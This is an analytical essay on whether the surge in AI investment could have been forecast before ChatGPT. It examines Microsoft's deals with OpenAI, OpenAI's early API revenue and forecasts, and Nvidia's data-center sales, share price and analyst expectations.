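Scott had changed his mind by June 2019. *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019) discusses BERT, a language model that Google had published the year before, whose larger version had 340 million parameters. Google had published the design, but Microsoft needed about six months to train a copy because its computing infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". Google had already had the model for at least six months by then, and had used the time to put it into products and work on larger models. A measure Microsoft tracked of how well Google Search answered questions had just risen by ten percentage points. Scott wrote that he had been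 wrong to dismiss the laboratories' game-playing projects, because the laboratories had since used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. He judged that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale".

Nadella forwarded the email to the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, as a good explanation of "why I want us to do this". Scott and Hood then asked the board to approve the $1 billion. According to GeekWire's report from the trial, Scott warned in their memo that Google had pulled ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results. He also argued that Azure needed a "frontier AI workload", meaning a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what kind of machines to build, as Google's own laboratories did for Google.

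Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, disagreed with the investment. Nadella said in his deposition that Gates had wanted the company to develop AI itself. In a 2025 interview quoted in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), Nadella recalled Gates warning him, "Yeah, you're going to burn this billion dollars." Both accounts come from Nadella, years after the investment had paid off, so the quotation may be sharper than what Gates actually said.

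The documents support the defensive explanation best. Google's lead was central to Scott's case to Nadella, Gates and the board, and fear of Amazon had kept the earlier discussion going when enthusiasm for OpenAI's research was low. The executives hoped to profit through cloud sales. Eight days before the announcement, Hood wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from Azure revenue than from the capped return on its stake.

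Some evidence also supports a narrower version of Brockman's scaling explanation. Scott was impressed by what larger models were already doing for Google's products, but the unredacted parts of his email don't mention brain-sized networks. Nadella testified that he and Scott had found OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than other approaches. His testimony is weaker evidence than Scott's 2019 email because he gave it after that work had succeeded, and while his company was a defendant.

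A forecaster could have reasoned that if Microsoft would spend $1 billion because it had trouble copying one Google model, Google might react the same way to an OpenAI product it could not quickly match. Rivalry could then raise spending at several companies at once, even if none of them had worked out what the models would earn. Someone reading the newspapers in July 2019 could have suspected this, but would not have known how alarmed Scott was.

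In 2019, though, there was little sign of a rush. Microsoft's $1 billion made up 85% of the capital in OpenAI's new company, according to GeekWire, so other investors had put in only about $180 million. Scott had heard the previous year that OpenAI was trying to raise $500 million. The $180 million and $500 million figures may not cover the same investments, but they suggest that most investors had heard OpenAI's case for scale and chose not to invest.

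### The deals of 2021 and 2023

Microsoft made three main deals with OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and outsiders learned of the second only when Microsoft announced the third. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a ruling from January 2026, gives the terms of all three.

| Date | Microsoft's investment | Most it could get back | Multiple | When the deal became public |
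|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 | July 2019 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 | January 2023 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025 | 6 | January 2023 |

The multiples give a rough idea of how confident Microsoft needed to be. If it would receive either the full amount or nothing, and we ignore cloud revenue and the years of waiting, it needed OpenAI to have a 5% chance of success to break even on the 2019 investment and about a 17% chance on the 2021 investment. Microsoft accepted worse terms on twice as much money, which suggests that its opinion of OpenAI had risen a good deal in the 20 months between the deals, during which GPT-3 appeared. This is only suggestive, because Hood expected most of the gain to come from Azure, and counting that revenue would lower both break-even chances.

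The three maximum returns add up to $92 billion, exactly the return on Microsoft's $13 billion that its president, Brad Smith, gave the board in January 2023. Smith's figure therefore looks like the most Microsoft could collect under the original limits, not a forecast, although GeekWire describes it as a projection. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero.

The 2019 agreement gave Microsoft the exclusive right to commercialize one OpenAI model for a year. That model was probably GPT-3, although the ruling does not name it. If it was, the license Microsoft announced in September 2020 fulfilled the 2019 agreement and should not be counted as new evidence of enthusiasm.

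The secrecy of the March 2021 deal mattered more. The deal committed Microsoft to as much as $2 billion and to building more supercomputers for OpenAI. A forecaster relying on published figures in 2021 or 2022 would have put Microsoft's commitment at $1 billion when it was up to $3 billion. The deal also shows that Brockman's timetable was more accurate than Nadella's reported decade, since OpenAI was negotiating for more money after about a year and a half. Jones could not have known about the contract when he wrote, soon after Microsoft signed it, that reality had fallen short of his fears of a spending race.

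### GPT-4 was finished before ChatGPT appeared

The clearest result of this hidden spending was GPT-4. When OpenAI released the model in March 2023, it disclosed that training had ended in August 2022. Training took about three months, so it began around May, half a year before ChatGPT's release.

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to develop GPT-4 cost more than twenty times as much as the computing for GPT-3 had about two years earlier. All of that increase came before ChatGPT had any revenue or users.

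The hardware for the final run would have cost about $800 million to buy, or four fifths of the total Microsoft had publicly promised. Under the contracts, Microsoft built the machines for OpenAI to use. On Jones's assumptions, the supercomputer that Microsoft announced in 2020 would have needed more than two years for a run of GPT-4's size, so Microsoft must have had a much more powerful machine running by the spring of 2022. It probably ordered the chips not long after the March 2021 deal.

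The cost of frontier training runs had already jumped before ChatGPT appeared, because of GPT-3's results and Microsoft's fear of falling behind, so ChatGPT can't explain that jump. People who predicted in 2020 that someone would soon pay for a much larger run were closer to being right than they could tell at the time.

Before ChatGPT existed, Microsoft was also preparing its largest investment in OpenAI. According to documents GeekWire examined, negotiations began in the summer of 2022. But at the trial, Musk's lawyer produced an email Nadella wrote in April 2022, when Microsoft was already preparing to invest another $10 billion. In it, Nadella worried that Microsoft might become the next IBM, which had lost the most valuable part of the personal-computer business to Microsoft, then a small supplier. He testified that the company could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one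 for OpenAI, so backing OpenAI meant taking scarce computing power away from its own researchers.

Microsoft and OpenAI had signed nothing by the summer, and the money depended partly on OpenAI reaching a revenue target. ChatGPT may well have made the final decision easier, but the idea cannot have come from ChatGPT, because Microsoft was already considering a $10 billion investment in April and ChatGPT did not come out until November.

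An outsider with access to all of these papers in the autumn of 2022 would have known that OpenAI had completed a training run many times more expensive than GPT-3's and that Microsoft's investment was about to rise from $3 billion to $13 billion. This would have been strong evidence that spending was about to grow, but little indication of how much. The full $13 billion, spread over several years, is less than 2% of what Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta plan to spend on capital projects in 2026 alone.

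Michael Wetter, who leads Microsoft's corporate development, testified in May 2026 that the company's total spending connected with OpenAI would exceed $100 billion by the end of June, including data centers and the cost of running OpenAI's models. That is several times more than Microsoft's three investments in OpenAI, because it also had to build enough computing capacity for hundreds of millions of people to use the models. None of the documents released so far shows that Nadella, Scott or Hood expected to spend that much before ChatGPT was released, although they knew more about OpenAI's plans than any outside forecaster did.

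## Paying customers before ChatGPT

In June 2020, OpenAI opened its API, a paid interface through which other companies' software sends text to a model and receives its output. The API was OpenAI's first commercial product and its first test of whether many people would pay to use a large language model, which Microsoft's investment had not shown. Until ChatGPT, it provided the most direct evidence of what customers wanted from GPT-3.

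### Selling text by the token

GPT-3 ran on OpenAI's computers, and API customers received only the text it produced. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) describes several companies' early uses of the model. Viable used it to summarize complaints from surveys and support chats, Algolia to answer readers' questions from news archives, and Fable Studio to write dialogue for a character from a children's story.

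OpenAI built the model before deciding what to sell. Brockman later admitted that this reversed the usual advice to startups, which is to start with a customer's need rather than "a technology in search of the solution" (Fortune, 2023). His team spent a couple of months listing possible products, such as "a medical thing or a legal thing". The API let OpenAI leave that search to its customers. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Kahn (2023) in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that the company had no idea writing software would become one of GPT-3's most popular uses until it saw people doing it.

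Access to GPT-3 was free at first for developers OpenAI admitted from a waiting list. OpenAI began charging on 1 October 2020. For $100 a month, a customer got 2 million tokens and paid 8 cents for each further thousand. For $400 a month, a customer got 10 million and paid 6 cents for each further thousand, according to The Next Web. Branwen, who made the price list public, estimated that 2 million tokens were about 3,000 pages, so a page cost roughly 3 cents. Synced (2020) reported fears that the prices would put GPT-3 out of reach of startups.

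Price wasn't the only limit on use. OpenAI reviewed every application before it could go into production, and it kept a waiting list until November 2021, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT-3 by two thirds*. Usage figures from before then therefore understate demand, by an amount nobody outside the company could estimate.

### What 4.5 billion words a day could have earned

In March 2021, nine months after the launch, OpenAI announced that more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, tens of thousands of developers were building on it, and it was generating an average of 4.5 billion words a day. OpenAI did not publish its revenue, but a forecaster could try to estimate it by multiplying the volume by the price.

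A thousand tokens make about 750 words, so 4.5 billion words a day is about 6 billion tokens. GPT-3 came in four sizes, and the largest, Davinci, cost 6 cents per thousand tokens. OpenAI cut that price by two thirds in September 2022, and its *Pricing* list from January 2023 gives 2 cents for Davinci, which confirms the earlier price. At 6 cents per thousand, 6 billion tokens would bring in $360,000 a day, or $131 million a year.

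The smaller models were far cheaper. In December 2022, Reuters reported in *ChatGPT owner OpenAI projects $1 billion in revenue by 2024* (Dastin, Hu and Dave, 2022) that OpenAI charged about a penny or a little more for 20,000 words. That matches the price of Ada, the smallest model, and would bring in only about $820,000 a year. The table applies four list prices to the volume of March 2021.

| Model and date of price | Price per 1,000 tokens | Revenue a year from 6 billion tokens a day |
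|---|---|---|
| Davinci, until September 2022 | $0.06 | $131 million |
| Davinci, January 2023 | $0.02 | $44 million |
| Curie, January 2023 | $0.002 | $4.4 million |
| Ada, January 2023 | $0.0004 | $0.9 million |

The highest estimate is 150 times the lowest, and OpenAI did not disclose which models its customers used. It also gave new users free tokens and negotiated prices with the largest buyers, both of which lowered the average price. But customers paid for the text they sent, which the table leaves out, as well as the text they received.

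Observers at the time could have checked the $131 million figure by dividing it among the 300 applications. If those applications had produced all the words, each would have averaged 15 million words a day and owed OpenAI about $440,000 a year at Davinci's price. Few young companies could pay that, so probably most of the traffic was free, discounted or on the smaller models, and real revenue was well below $131 million.

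The announcement was good evidence that developers found GPT-3 useful for many different things, but much weaker evidence that they would pay a lot for it. A company with a mildly successful product would also have published its most impressive number, so the figure of 4.5 billion words a day should have raised the odds of a surge in AI investment only a little.

### OpenAI's revenue in 2022

The best-supported figure for OpenAI's 2022 revenue is $28 million. The Information reported it in August 2023 as the total for the year before OpenAI began charging for ChatGPT. Kahn had already seen company documents that projected just under $30 million for that year. The reported result is reassuringly close to the forecast, although neither figure comes from published accounts.

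Other published figures seem to come from mistakes or different measures. The Decoder's *OpenAI shatters revenue expectations, predicted to generate over $1 billion* assigns the $28 million to 2021, but it summarizes The Information's report, which gives the year as 2022. People Matters' *OpenAI, creator of ChatGPT, aims for $29 billion valuation in fundraising efforts* reports that OpenAI expected about $80 million in 2022, but Dastin and colleagues gave that figure for Jasper, a writing-tool company that was an OpenAI customer.

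The largest discrepancy is in Sacra's *OpenAI*, an investor-research page, which reports that revenue grew to $200 million in 2022. This figure may be one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The New York Times, quoted in Willison (2024), reported that monthly revenue reached $300 million in August 2024, up 1,700% since the beginning of 2023. That is an 18-fold increase, which implies monthly revenue of nearly $17 million in early 2023, or $200 million a year. OpenAI could have been earning at that rate around the turn of the year and still have taken in only $28 million in all of 2022.

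OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022 covers only the nonprofit parent, which had revenue of $44,485. It records no share of income from the company that ran the API, so it doesn't show how much API customers paid.

If OpenAI had sold text in 2022 at the same rate as in March 2021, its $28 million in revenue would work out to about 1.3 cents per thousand tokens, roughly a fifth of Davinci's price for most of that year. The true average was probably lower, because volume was growing and some of the revenue came from DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator.

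OpenAI's costs were much larger than its revenue. The documents Kahn saw projected $416 million for computing and data, $89 million for staff and $39 million for other expenses. Kahn gives the total, $544.5 million, as the net loss, but subtracting revenue would bring the loss closer to $515 million, unless the expenses were already net of it. On either reading, sales covered about 5% of what OpenAI spent, and it needed outside money for the rest.

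OpenAI had aimed much higher. According to GeekWire, Murati testified that the goal people inside the company cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI needed to reach that figure to justify Microsoft's next investment of up to $10 billion. OpenAI hired more salespeople and expanded its business with large companies, but it reached little more than a quarter of the target. Microsoft invested anyway in January 2023. Either the target was less binding than Altman told his staff, or ChatGPT had changed the case for investing by then.

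### Products built on the models

Some of the money customers paid for language models in 2022 went to companies other than OpenAI. Dastin and colleagues reported that Jasper, which used OpenAI's technology to draft advertisements, emails and blog posts, had attracted 80,000 marketers and expected its revenue to double to about $80 million that year, nearly three times as much as OpenAI's.

If all 80,000 were paying, they paid about $1,000 each. Before the price cut, $1,000 bought more than 12 million words from GPT-3's largest model through the API, which is more than any marketer needs in a year. Jasper's customers were evidently paying more for a product that was easy to use and suited to their work than for the words themselves. Knowing this would have given a forecaster reason to think that the API's revenue understated how much companies could earn from language models. But Jasper's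 figure came from an unnamed source two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so it could not have improved a forecast made before then.

GitHub Copilot was more visible. GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, released a preview in June 2021. Copilot suggests code as a programmer types, and it ran on Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on code. GitHub counted more than 1.2 million developers in the preview, and in June 2022 it began charging $10 a month. If one in ten had paid (a hypothetical share), GitHub would have collected about $14 million a year, half of OpenAI's revenue.

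Copilot was the closest public precedent for selling ChatGPT by subscription. Individuals paid a flat monthly fee for help from a language model and did not have to build anything themselves. These programmers were unusually good customers because they spend their days typing text that a machine can check, and their time is expensive. Copilot's success made it reasonable to expect similar tools for lawyers or accountants, but gave no reason to expect that schoolchildren and retirees would want one.

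Investors had noticed generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images, before ChatGPT. Cohere, which was developing commercial language products, raised $125 million in February 2022. Adept raised $65 million in April, and Stability AI announced $101 million in funding after releasing its image generator in August. According to Kahn, the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote in September that generative AI could create "trillions of dollars of economic value". These signals were public, but the three rounds totaled $291 million, roughly 0.2% of what Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta spent on capital projects that year.

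### The investors who declined

Several large venture capital firms declined to invest in OpenAI in 2022. Dastin and colleagues reported that the firms doubted whether OpenAI could justify a higher valuation or compete with Google. The firms would also have had to accept OpenAI's limit on investors' returns.

Their doubts were reasonable. A sale of existing shares had recently valued OpenAI at $20 billion, more than 700 times its revenue for the year. A buyer at that price had to believe that sales would grow several hundredfold or that the company had value beyond its sales. Sacra lists OpenAI's valuation in 2026 as $1.25 trillion, over 60 times higher, so those who refused to invest missed a very large gain, even allowing for dilution from new shares.

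These firms evaluated young companies for a living, and OpenAI had approached them for money. If they saw its revenue and costs, as investors normally do before a deal, those figures did not lead them to expect the surge. Publishing the accounts in October 2022 might even have made outside forecasters more cautious, because OpenAI, though famous for its technology, had sales of about $28 million a year and costs of more than $500 million.

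### The forecast of $1 billion

OpenAI's forecast is the best measure of how surprising its later revenue was. Dastin and colleagues reported on 15 December 2022 that OpenAI had told investors to expect revenue of $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024. Revenue would have to grow about sevenfold in the first year and fivefold in the second, which would be ambitious for any company.

The report appeared 15 days after ChatGPT's release, but OpenAI may have made the forecast before the release. Three people briefed on a "recent pitch" to investors described it, and OpenAI had been trying to raise money for much of the year. Kahn found the same two numbers in documents that still treated 2022 revenue as a projection, which suggests that the documents date from before the end of December. But Kahn describes the forecast as relying on ChatGPT to attract customers, which may be Kahn's interpretation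 or may come from the documents.

It is unclear from the available evidence whether OpenAI made the forecast before or after 30 November. It probably had at most a few weeks of experience with ChatGPT at the time. If the forecast came first, it shows what the company expected from the API and its other existing products. If it came afterwards, OpenAI underestimated ChatGPT even after a million people had signed up in five days, which would make the later revenue more surprising.

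OpenAI's 2023 revenue exceeded its forecast of $200 million. By August the company was earning more than $80 million a month, according to The Information, nearly five times the monthly average needed to meet the forecast. The Information's *OpenAI’s Revenue Crossed $1.3 Billion Annualized Rate* reports that by October revenue had reached a pace of $1.3 billion a year, largely from ChatGPT subscriptions. ChatGPT alone brought in $700 million in 2023, three and a half times the forecast for the whole company.

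OpenAI expected $3.7 billion in revenue for 2024, with $2.7 billion from ChatGPT and $1 billion from other businesses using its technology, according to documents described in Fortune (2024). In 2022, it had forecast a total of $1 billion for 2024. That forecast was about right for the kind of business OpenAI already had, but too low overall by about the amount it later expected from ChatGPT.

The match is partly luck, because ChatGPT's fame brought in business customers too, and by 2024 OpenAI was selling much better models than it had in 2022. Still, it suggests that someone who studied the API's customers carefully could have forecast sales to businesses well but missed nearly three quarters of the company's revenue. *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* (Garfinkle, 2026) describes leaked accounts that put total revenue for 2025 at $13.07 billion.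 That is about 470 times the 2022 figure.

Even an accurate forecast of $1 billion in sales for OpenAI would not have been enough to predict a surge in AI investment. That amount was less than 1% of what the four largest cloud and internet companies already spent on capital projects in 2022. A forecaster also had to predict that these companies would build far ahead of revenue.

### What OpenAI expected of ChatGPT

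OpenAI began building ChatGPT in early 2022 as a way to improve its models, since people's replies to a chatbot would show where it had gone wrong. Brockman told Kahn that early testers weren't sure what to talk to it about. OpenAI switched to chatbots for particular professions, but had trouble finding the right data. It then decided to release the general version, though Brockman recalled thinking, "I don't know if this is going to work."

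Altman called ChatGPT a "research preview" that used existing technology. Two members of OpenAI's board testified that they had learned of its release from Twitter, according to GeekWire. Some employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an Atlantic passage quoted by Willison (2023). ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Altman said in January 2023 that he had expected "one order of magnitude less of everything".

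The bets, if The Atlantic's source remembered them correctly, were made before anyone knew the outcome, so hindsight could not have affected them. Later claims of surprise may be less reliable, because people can enjoy saying how little they expected an enormous success, and OpenAI had reasons to play down a release it had not discussed with its board. But OpenAI also had no paid version ready and too little computing capacity for the people who came, which suggests that it did not expect so much demand. Alan Cowen, a former Google researcher who ran another AI company, told Reuters that he didn't think OpenAI had meant to make a business out of ChatGPT and that it was only then considering how to charge for it.

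OpenAI's staff had more than two years of API records showing varied and growing demand from businesses and programmers. They knew which applications were growing and what customers asked the model to do. But they couldn't tell from these records how many people would use a free chatbot on a web page, because the API served developers, and the public mostly used GPT-3 through products that others had each designed for one task.

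The trials of ChatGPT came closer to measuring that demand, but they wrongly suggested it was weak. A few testers who don't know what to ask can make a product look unpromising, but millions of people trying it at once will find uses and show them to one another. ChatGPT's early users posted the recipes and television comedy scripts it wrote and the code it debugged, so newcomers had some idea of what to ask.

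OpenAI began selling a subscription for $20 a month on 1 February 2023. Shortly before that, Altman told Nadella that ChatGPT had 6 million daily users, which was all OpenAI's computers could handle, and that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up.

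## Nvidia's data-center sales and what investors expected of them

OpenAI kept its accounts private, but Nvidia, which made the chips OpenAI used, is a listed company and has to report its sales every quarter. Those reports include data-center revenue, which covers the chips, systems and networking equipment that customers install in data centers. This figure was public before ChatGPT, and professional investors followed it. It helps show whether chip sales were already heading toward a surge in AI investment and how large a surge investors expected.

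### Why chip sales are a blurred measure

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips, and its data-center revenue records purchases customers have made rather than announced plans, which they can still cancel. But the figure leaves out spending on buildings, electricity and the chips that Google designs for itself. It also includes equipment for work unrelated to AI, such as weather simulation. And it lags behind demand, because Nvidia can sell only as many chips as its manufacturer can make.

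Prices also make the measure less precise. Between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2026, Nvidia's total revenue grew eightfold, but the cost of the goods it sold grew only 6.6-fold, so part of the growth in spending went to Nvidia's profit margin rather than to extra hardware.

Nvidia's recent sales figures are harder to interpret than the older ones because Nvidia has helped AI startups borrow money to buy its chips. This makes it less clear how much they would buy without that help, a Columbia business professor told Estrada (2026), in *With Jensen Huang back as CEO, Nvidia’s SEC probe puts CFO Colette*. Nvidia also spent $17.5 billion in fiscal 2026 on stakes in private companies. If those companies had spent all of it on Nvidia's products, it would account for 9% of that year's data-center revenue. That figure excludes the loans Nvidia guaranteed. US regulators are reportedly investigating Nvidia's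 accounting, but their precise focus is unclear.

### Eleven years of sales

Nvidia's accounting year ends in late January, so fiscal 2022 is roughly calendar 2021. The first two figures in the table come from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2017 Results* and the others from its later results.

| Fiscal year | Data-center revenue | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $0.34 billion | |
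| 2017 | $0.83 billion | 145% |
| 2018 | $1.93 billion | 133% |
| 2019 | $2.93 billion | 52% |
| 2020 | $2.98 billion | 2% |
| 2021 | $6.70 billion | 124% |
| 2022 | $10.61 billion | 58% |
| 2023 | $15.0 billion | 41% |
| 2024 | $47.5 billion | 217% |
| 2025 | $115.2 billion | 142% |
| 2026 | $193.7 billion | 68% |

Growth has since sped up again. Nvidia (2026) reported data-center revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2026, and the company reported $107.6 billion for the next quarter. Revenue for those six months was higher than for all of fiscal 2026, and revenue for the later quarter alone was ten times that of all of fiscal 2022.

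Nvidia's data-center sales were already growing fast before ChatGPT. They rose 31-fold in the six years to fiscal 2022, an average of 78% a year, and another 18-fold in the next four years, an average of 107% a year.

### What customers were buying before 2022

Nvidia's releases do not divide data-center revenue between training models, running finished ones and scientific computing. In 2017, TOP500's *Nvidia Reports Strong First Quarter on Record Datacenter Revenue* described traditional scientific computing as a large part of the business but credited the growth to deep learning. By early 2020, Nvidia attributed the growth to record sales of two chips, the V100 for training and the T4 for running models. For fiscal 2022, Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2022) attributes the 58% rise in data-center revenue mainly to chips for training and running models. It lists language processing and recommender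 models, which select the posts, videos or products each user sees, as example uses.

The rise in chip sales was good evidence that companies found AI useful, but weak evidence that they would soon pay for much larger language models. Internet companies already earned money from those recommender models, so they could keep buying chips for them even if large language models failed. The biggest language-model projects made up only a small part of Nvidia's sales. The GPUs in the supercomputer Microsoft built for OpenAI in 2020 cost perhaps $100 million, a tenth of Nvidia's data-center revenue in its best quarter up to then. The hardware for GPT-4, at an estimated $800 million, would equal less than 8% of data-center revenue for fiscal 2022.

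Some of Nvidia's growth also came from an acquisition. In April 2020 it paid about $7 billion for Mellanox, an Israeli-American company that made networking equipment for data centers, and began counting Mellanox's sales as its own. Mellanox had sold about $1.33 billion of equipment in 2019, its last full year as an independent company. Nvidia owned it for nine months of fiscal 2021 and all of fiscal 2022. The next table removes Mellanox's sales in two ways, first assuming they stayed at the 2019 rate and then assuming they doubled.

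| | Fiscal 2020 | Fiscal 2021 | Fiscal 2022 | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | $3.0 billion | $6.7 billion | $10.6 billion | 89% |
| Without Mellanox, sales unchanged | $3.0 billion | $5.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 76% |
| Without Mellanox, sales doubled | $3.0 billion | $4.7 billion | $8.0 billion | 63% |

Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox made its data-center sales appear to grow faster than they did, mostly in fiscal 2021, but without Mellanox they still grew at least 63% a year. Excluding all of Mellanox's sales probably goes too far, because large training runs need fast networks and some of that equipment was also AI investment.

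The pandemic may explain some of Nvidia's growth, but its effect is harder to estimate. From March 2020, people worked, shopped and watched films at home, and cloud companies needed more machines to serve them. Data-center revenue kept growing as offices reopened, and in the quarter to January 2022 it was 71% higher than a year earlier, which suggests that the pandemic was not the main cause. Revenue then stopped growing for most of 2022, possibly because pandemic demand was fading late.

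Cryptocurrency mining distorted Nvidia's data-center sales less than its other sales in these years. Nvidia recorded the $550 million it earned from special mining chips in fiscal 2022 under a separate heading, and miners otherwise mostly bought gaming cards.

### The year that looked like a stall

In February 2018, Fortune (2018) quoted an analyst at the bank Nomura who thought Nvidia's data-center growth was accelerating and expected sales to rise another 64% that year. Data-center sales rose 52% that year and 2% the next.

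Data-center sales were weak for most of fiscal 2020, which the full-year figure doesn't show. CRN's *Nvidia T4, V100 Sales Push Data Center To Double-Digit Growth* reports record data-center revenue of $968 million for the last quarter, up 43%. Subtracting the fourth quarter from both years leaves revenue for the first nine months about 11% below the same period a year before. Nvidia's total revenue fell 7% over the year, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Releases Q4 FY2020 Earnings*.

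In December 2019, when this decline was the latest news, Pesenti predicted that spending on experiments would hit a limit. Nvidia's accounts supported his prediction at the time, and the largest training runs were also no longer growing quickly.

They had different causes, though. A few very large cloud companies had bought heavily in 2018 and then cut back while they put the chips to use. When so few customers place such large orders, sales can fall for a year even if no one has changed their mind about AI. Data-center revenue grew by well over half in fiscal 2021, even without Mellanox, so the pause turned out to mean little. A flat year was slightly more likely if spending had reached a lasting limit than if a surge was coming, so it was reasonable to lower the odds of a surge a little.

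### Extending the trend

A forecaster in early 2022 could have ignored the arguments about AI and assumed that Nvidia's data-center revenue would keep growing 50% a year, close to its 53% average over the previous four years. A bolder forecaster might have used the 78% average since fiscal 2016.

| Fiscal year | 50% a year | 78% a year | Actual | Actual ÷ 50% trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $15.9 billion | $18.8 billion | $15.0 billion | 0.94 |
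| 2024 | $23.9 billion | $33.4 billion | $47.5 billion | 2.0 |
| 2025 | $35.8 billion | $59.4 billion | $115.2 billion | 3.2 |
| 2026 | $53.7 billion | $105.4 billion | $193.7 billion | 3.6 |

The 50% trend predicted data-center sales well for one year, which included ChatGPT's first two months. The next year, sales were twice what the trend predicted, and the gap kept growing. The trend would put sales for all of fiscal 2027 at about $81 billion, which is less than Nvidia sold in three months.

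The bolder forecast stayed within a factor of two in all four years, but there was little reason to prefer it in 2022. Its 78% average growth rate was so high because sales started from almost nothing in fiscal 2016, and companies rarely keep growing that fast once they are large. The forecast also implied $105 billion in sales of Nvidia equipment, which few people would have believed because it equaled 70% of the roughly $150 billion that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together spent on capital projects of every kind in 2022. Accepting the forecast meant assuming that those budgets would grow enormously, which was itself in question.

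Nvidia's quarterly data-center sales would not have helped anyone predict the surge. They were about $3.75 billion in the quarter to April 2022 and about $3.6 billion in the quarter to January 2023. Sales for the full year grew 41% because the previous year had been much weaker. When ChatGPT appeared, sales had been flat for months, for the second time in four years.

### Falling sales and investment in 2022

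On 16 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT's release, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $5.93 billion, 17% less than a year earlier. Operating income had fallen by more than 75%. For the full year, Nvidia (2023) reported flat revenue of $27.0 billion, with gaming sales down 27%. Growth in data-center sales had roughly made up for the declines elsewhere, so total revenue did not show that AI was the healthiest part of the business.

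In early 2022, Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity stood at $9.0 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Nvidia attributed the rise to longer delivery times throughout the supply chain. The commitments were a response to the shortages of 2021, and they left the company with too many chips. Within a year, its inventory had doubled to $5.2 billion. The rise in commitments can look like preparation for the AI surge in hindsight, but it was no more likely to occur if a surge was coming, so it doesn't count as an early signal.

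Investors were also putting less money into young AI companies. Stanford University's 2023 AI Index put private AI investment in 2022 at $91.9 billion, about 27% less than in 2021 and the first yearly fall in a decade. The final count came out only after ChatGPT's release, but the decline was visible during 2022, and Branwen had warned in May that venture capital was drying up. Rising interest rates hurt startups of every kind that year, which weakens the fall as evidence against AI. It was also a poor guide to chip purchases, since the cloud companies could pay for those out of their own profits. Still, the fall should have lowered the expectations of any forecaster who had treated rising investment in 2021 as a sign of a coming surge.

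### What the share price and market researchers implied

In August 2021, the market-research company IDC forecast that worldwide spending on AI software, hardware and services would rise from about $342 billion that year to more than $500 billion in 2024. Most of IDC's total was business software with some AI in it, so it isn't directly comparable to what companies now spend on data centers, though the 2024 figure seems close. The growth rate is a better comparison. IDC expected spending to grow about 14% a year, a steady rate like that of other successful kinds of business software.

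Share prices reflect expectations over a longer period than most published forecasts, because a buyer is paying for a share of all the company's future profits. At the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, Nvidia's shares cost about $146, half their price a year earlier. Nvidia had almost 2.5 billion shares, so that price valued the company at roughly $360 billion, or 43 times its yearly profit by its preferred measure, which leaves out some costs.

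Investors pay that much only if they expect profits to grow. Suppose they wanted a return of 10% a year and thought that in five years the shares would sell for 20 times profits, a more ordinary price. Nvidia would then need profits of about $29 billion in the fifth year, or growth of 28% a year. This was an optimistic forecast for a company whose sales were shrinking. Nvidia's profits passed $29 billion in the first year and reached $120 billion in the third.

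The same assumptions give a rough upper limit on how likely investors thought the surge was. If they had known that Nvidia would earn $120 billion in fiscal 2026, they would have expected it to be worth 20 times that amount in three years. That is $2.4 trillion, or $1.8 trillion when discounted to the end of 2022. Nvidia's actual value then was a fifth of this, so investors gave such an outcome at most a 20% chance, even if they thought the company would otherwise be worthless. If they thought it would be worth $250 billion without a surge, the chance falls to about 7%.

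Share prices reflect many things besides AI. Some of them strengthen the conclusion, since any part of the $360 billion that investors paid for Nvidia's gaming business leaves less for AI. High interest rates and general pessimism weaken it by making investors demand a larger return, but even if they had wanted 20% a year, the upper limit would rise only from 20% to 26%. Using a multiple other than 20 times profits would change the numbers, but no plausible multiple would imply that investors expected the surge.

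### The forecast of May 2023

On 24 May 2023, almost six months after ChatGPT's release, Nvidia forecast revenue of $11 billion for the quarter to July. Analysts had expected $7.15 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia’s stock soars 26% on strong sales forecast amid surging demand* (2023). Nvidia's forecast was 54% higher, an unusually large gap for a quarter that had begun more than three weeks earlier. The shares rose by about 25%, although they had already more than doubled since January. Two analysts quoted in Fortune's *The ‘jaw dropping’ guidance heard around the world* (2023) wrote that "the new gold rush is upon us".

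Nvidia had not predicted the rise in sales much earlier. In February it forecast revenue of $6.5 billion for the quarter to April, and the actual figure was $7.2 billion. Revenue for the quarter to July reached $13.5 billion, which exceeded even the May forecast.

A wrong estimate of one quarter's revenue is poor evidence of what analysts believed about the future of AI. For quarterly estimates, analysts mostly adjust the company's own forecast, and they have little reason to say what will happen in three years. Revenue also depends on how many chips Nvidia can get made, so an analyst could have expected enormous demand and still predicted modest sales.

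Longer forecasts don't have these weaknesses, but they were also too low. Morningstar, an investment research company, had expected data-center revenue to grow 19% a year for five years, which would have doubled fiscal 2023's $15 billion by fiscal 2027. It still held that forecast in May 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous, though the forecast was far lower than an extension of the old trend. After Nvidia's announcement, Morningstar raised the rate to 30% and expected revenue to double by fiscal 2025 instead. Actual revenue that year was nearly four times the new forecast.

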